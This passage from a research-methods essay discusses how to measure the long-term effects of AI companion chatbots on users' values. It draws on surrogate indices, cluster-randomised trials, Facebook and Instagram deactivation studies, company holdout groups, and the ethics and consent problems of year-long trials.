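Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. They need two sets of data: an experiment that recorded only early outcomes, and a separate sample of people with both early and late outcomes. The second sample shows how strongly each early outcome predicts the late one. With two surrogates and a linear model,

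long-run effect = b₁ × (effect on surrogate 1) + b₂ × (effect on surrogate 2)

where b₁ and b₂ come from the second sample and the two effects come from the experiment.

"The Surrogate Index" tested its method on a job-training programme in California that had followed people for nine years. It set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Predictions based on employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters came close to the programme's actual long-run effects.

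The method requires that assignment in the experiment was random, or as good as random, and that early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both samples. It also requires that, among people with the same early outcomes, the treatment does not help predict the late outcome. Value scores taken just after a conversation would probably fail this last condition.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a conversation with ChatGPT raised personal focus by 0.51 standard deviations. If people's personal focus in an ordinary panel correlated 0.7 with their personal focus two years later, the surrogate method would predict a long-run effect of 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.36 standard deviations. But the effect had almost disappeared by the end of the same session. The prediction fails because most people with high scores in the panel have cared about success for years, so their scores stay high, while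 a ten-minute chat can raise a score without creating that long-standing concern.

Surrogates can also miss slow effects. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method on nine long trials of treatments such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poorer countries. The method underestimated positive long-run effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, partly because the early surveys did not measure all the ways the treatments worked. This average error is larger than the visible effect of 0.04 in the candidate study.

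Online platforms have more experience than anyone in studying long-term effects on users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data. However, for a random set of users, Facebook once weakened the part of its ranking system that demotes low-quality posts. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. The effects of an AI companion could reverse in the same way if it is pleasant at first but slowly crowds out friends.

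These experiments mostly measured how much people used a product, so their findings may not apply to values. For values, the best surrogates may be changes in a person's circumstances. If the woman in the opening example has lost touch with two friends after six months, that is probably a better predictor of her second year than her answers to a questionnaire. The candidate study could test this idea, because it would record both early and late outcomes. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build up a library of surrogates that have worked, so that later trials can be shorter, but researchers would have to run long trials first to build it.

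### Randomising schools and friendship groups

If encouraged participants influence friends in the other group, the difference between the groups shrinks. Researchers can avoid this, and measure the influence, by assigning whole circles of friends together. They might encourage nobody in some circles, half the members in others and everybody in the rest.

Researchers could then compare the unencouraged members of the mixed circles with people in circles where nobody received encouragement. Any difference would be due to the encouragement their friends received. Comparing the fully encouraged circles with the unencouraged ones would show what happens when a person's whole circle has easy access to a companion. Friends resemble each other for many reasons, but this does not bias the results because circles are assigned to treatments at random.

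It does make them less precise. Ten friends who think alike provide less information than ten strangers. If each circle has m members and a share ρ of the variation in values lies between circles, researchers need

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many people. With circles of six and ρ = 0.1, the 8,300 people in each group would become about 12,500. Circles of friends also overlap, so some influence would still leak between them.

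Schools have clearer boundaries. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) registers a plan to randomise between 30 and 36 school year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England. For six weeks, half of the year groups will use an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it at night. In the other half, the app will only record use. University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* calls the trial the world's first major scientific trial of reducing social media use among adolescents.

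Restricting a whole year group matters because a teenager who leaves a group chat alone misses what the others are saying, while a year group that leaves together may start talking elsewhere. The target of 4,500 pupils is about 136 per year group. If 2% of the variation in anxiety, the main outcome, lies between year groups, the design effect is 3.7, and the trial would be about as informative as one that randomised 1,200 pupils individually. Every school will also have both restricted and comparison year groups, so siblings and friends in different years could still influence each other.

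### What social media trials achieved

The experiments by Allcott and colleagues were part of a study of the 2020 US election by academics and Meta. Staying off Facebook reduced people's political activity, mainly online, by 0.17 standard deviations and their knowledge of recent news by about 0.10. Its effect on how closely people's opinions on political issues followed party lines was close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out anything larger than 0.04 in either direction. A separate analysis, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025), found that people felt slightly better without Facebook (0.06) or Instagram (0.04).

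Other experiments in the project changed people's feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, showed some users posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order Meta's algorithm chose. Another experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that these changes greatly altered what people saw over three months but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes.

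These results show that researchers can measure very small effects on attitudes outside a laboratory. They also suggest that companions' effects may be modest, though the comparison is loose. American voters had firm views on the parties and heard about the election from many sources, while a user may discuss a friendship with nobody except her companion. The two groups in the deactivation experiments also had different access for only five weeks, and Allcott and colleagues warn that a longer absence could have different effects.

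A dispute about the feed experiment bears directly on companions. Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of what people saw in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to make such content less visible after the election. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%.

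The random assignment was still sound, and the experiment correctly compared two feeds as they were in late 2020, but the algorithm may not have been typical. If the changes reduced untrustworthy content by 24% throughout and left the chronological feed alone, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, not 41% less. The changes covered only part of the experiment, so the right figure may lie between the two.

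Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced that it was changing the algorithm but that the researchers did not discuss this widely. Chatbot companies also change their products often, so researchers running a two-year trial should keep a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its memory. They could also rerun a fixed set of conversations every week to detect changes they weren't told about.

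### Company holdouts and access to data

Companies can run longer experiments than universities. When they introduce a feature, they sometimes leave out a random set of users, known as a holdout group, and follow them for years. By 2022, Facebook had kept ads out of some users' feeds for more than nine years. That year, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues measured how much Facebook was worth to 53,083 people and found no significant difference between those who saw ads and those who did not (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025).

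A chatbot company could do the same with memory, or with a less sycophantic model, and invite both groups to fill in a values questionnaire every year. This would estimate the disposition effect among ordinary users, without the cost of recruiting anyone. It could not estimate the access effect, since people without one company's chatbot can use another's.

Sigerson and colleagues note that in holdouts, companies often keep adding features for one group and not the other, so after two years the comparison covers a whole series of changes. Users who have left may also be hard to survey, and a companion that made people unhappy enough to leave would then look better than it was.

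Independent researchers can rarely use such groups. "An academic can't do it alone," says Nils Wernerfelt, who worked on the advertising study, in Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media or do they*. The 2020 election project is a model for cooperation. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, Meta could not block publication, and the team registered its plans before it had the data. But Meta controlled the platform, and Bagchi and colleagues say that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the emergency changes, and that social media companies have since become less open with data.

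To study AI companions, researchers would need to know which model each consenting participant talked to, when that model changed and how much the participant used it. They might not need to read the conversations, because the company could use software on its own computers to score the messages for agreement or flattery and release only the scores. This would protect the privacy of both the users and the friends they talk about.

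### Objections to a long trial

By the time researchers publish a two-year trial, companies will have replaced the chatbot it tested. Researchers can at least keep the chatbot the same during the trial by running a model whose weights are public, as Kirk and colleagues did. To relate their results to other products, they also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking behavior, and the typical 2025 model matched their own at a steering level of 0.28. If a later trial measured the effects of this behavior at several levels, researchers could place a new chatbot on the same scale and estimate its effects.

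Measuring a trait such as warmth in each model version accounts only for changes in that trait. A newer model may be no warmer than an old one but much better at arguing, so its effects could differ. Freezing the model would avoid this problem, but a frozen model would seem dated after a year, and participants might leave it for something better. A trial could instead upgrade the model for everyone while keeping each person's assigned disposition the same. It would then estimate the effect of a disposition across a series of models, which is closer to what users experience.

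People may respond differently to a companion they chose than to one they were assigned. Randomly encouraging people to use a companion partly addresses this, because they still decide whether and how much to use it. To test whether choosing the disposition matters, researchers could let a random half of users pick their companion's disposition and randomly assign one to the rest. If agreeable companions changed values more among users who picked them, the reason could be the act of choosing or differences in who chooses them. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask everyone's preference first, then compare people who wanted the same disposition and got it, either by choice or by chance.

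The ethical objection is harder to answer. If researchers only encourage one group to use a companion, the other group can still use one. But giving thousands of people a sycophantic chatbot for a year is difficult to defend if the researchers suspect that it harms them. They could test only dispositions found in chatbots already on the market, monitor participants for distress and set rules in advance for stopping early. Kirk and colleagues used continuous monitoring in their four-week trial. A trial that stops early because of harm will not measure lasting change, but researchers should accept that.

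Informed consent is another difficulty. Participants cannot agree to the most important risk, that a companion might change their values, unless the researchers tell them about it. But telling them may lead them to watch for changes and report them. Telling both groups the same thing seems the best compromise, and the friends' reports would help to show whether participants had only convinced themselves that they had changed.

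Researchers probably cannot encourage minors to use a companion, but they can restrict use, as the Bradford trial does for social media. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), commissioned by the British government, studied how 13- to 17-year-olds experienced restrictions, including a limit of 15 minutes a day. The Bradford trial has ethical approval, but its registration lists the risks that pupils may lose support from friends or face bullying after being left out of events. Like other abstention trials, it is also limited because stopping use may not reverse the effects of starting.

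Finally, companions may change a whole society in ways that no trial of individuals can detect. If they lead everyone to expect endless patience from a listener, a trial comparing people with and without companions will find no difference in that expectation. Assigning companions at random to whole circles of friends would capture some of this, but not changes in films, schools or the law. Allcott and colleagues similarly note that deactivating a few thousand Facebook accounts does not change what news outlets cover, though removing Facebook altogether could.

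Researchers could look for such a shift by repeating the same values survey in many countries, starting now, and comparing countries where companions spread early with those where they spread late. This evidence would be much weaker than a trial's, because the countries would differ in other ways and values change for many reasons. But a trial could help researchers interpret it. If a trial found that a companion's disposition moved individual users toward independence and away from duty, that kind of companion would be a more plausible cause of the same shift appearing first in countries where it was popular than if the trial had found no effect.
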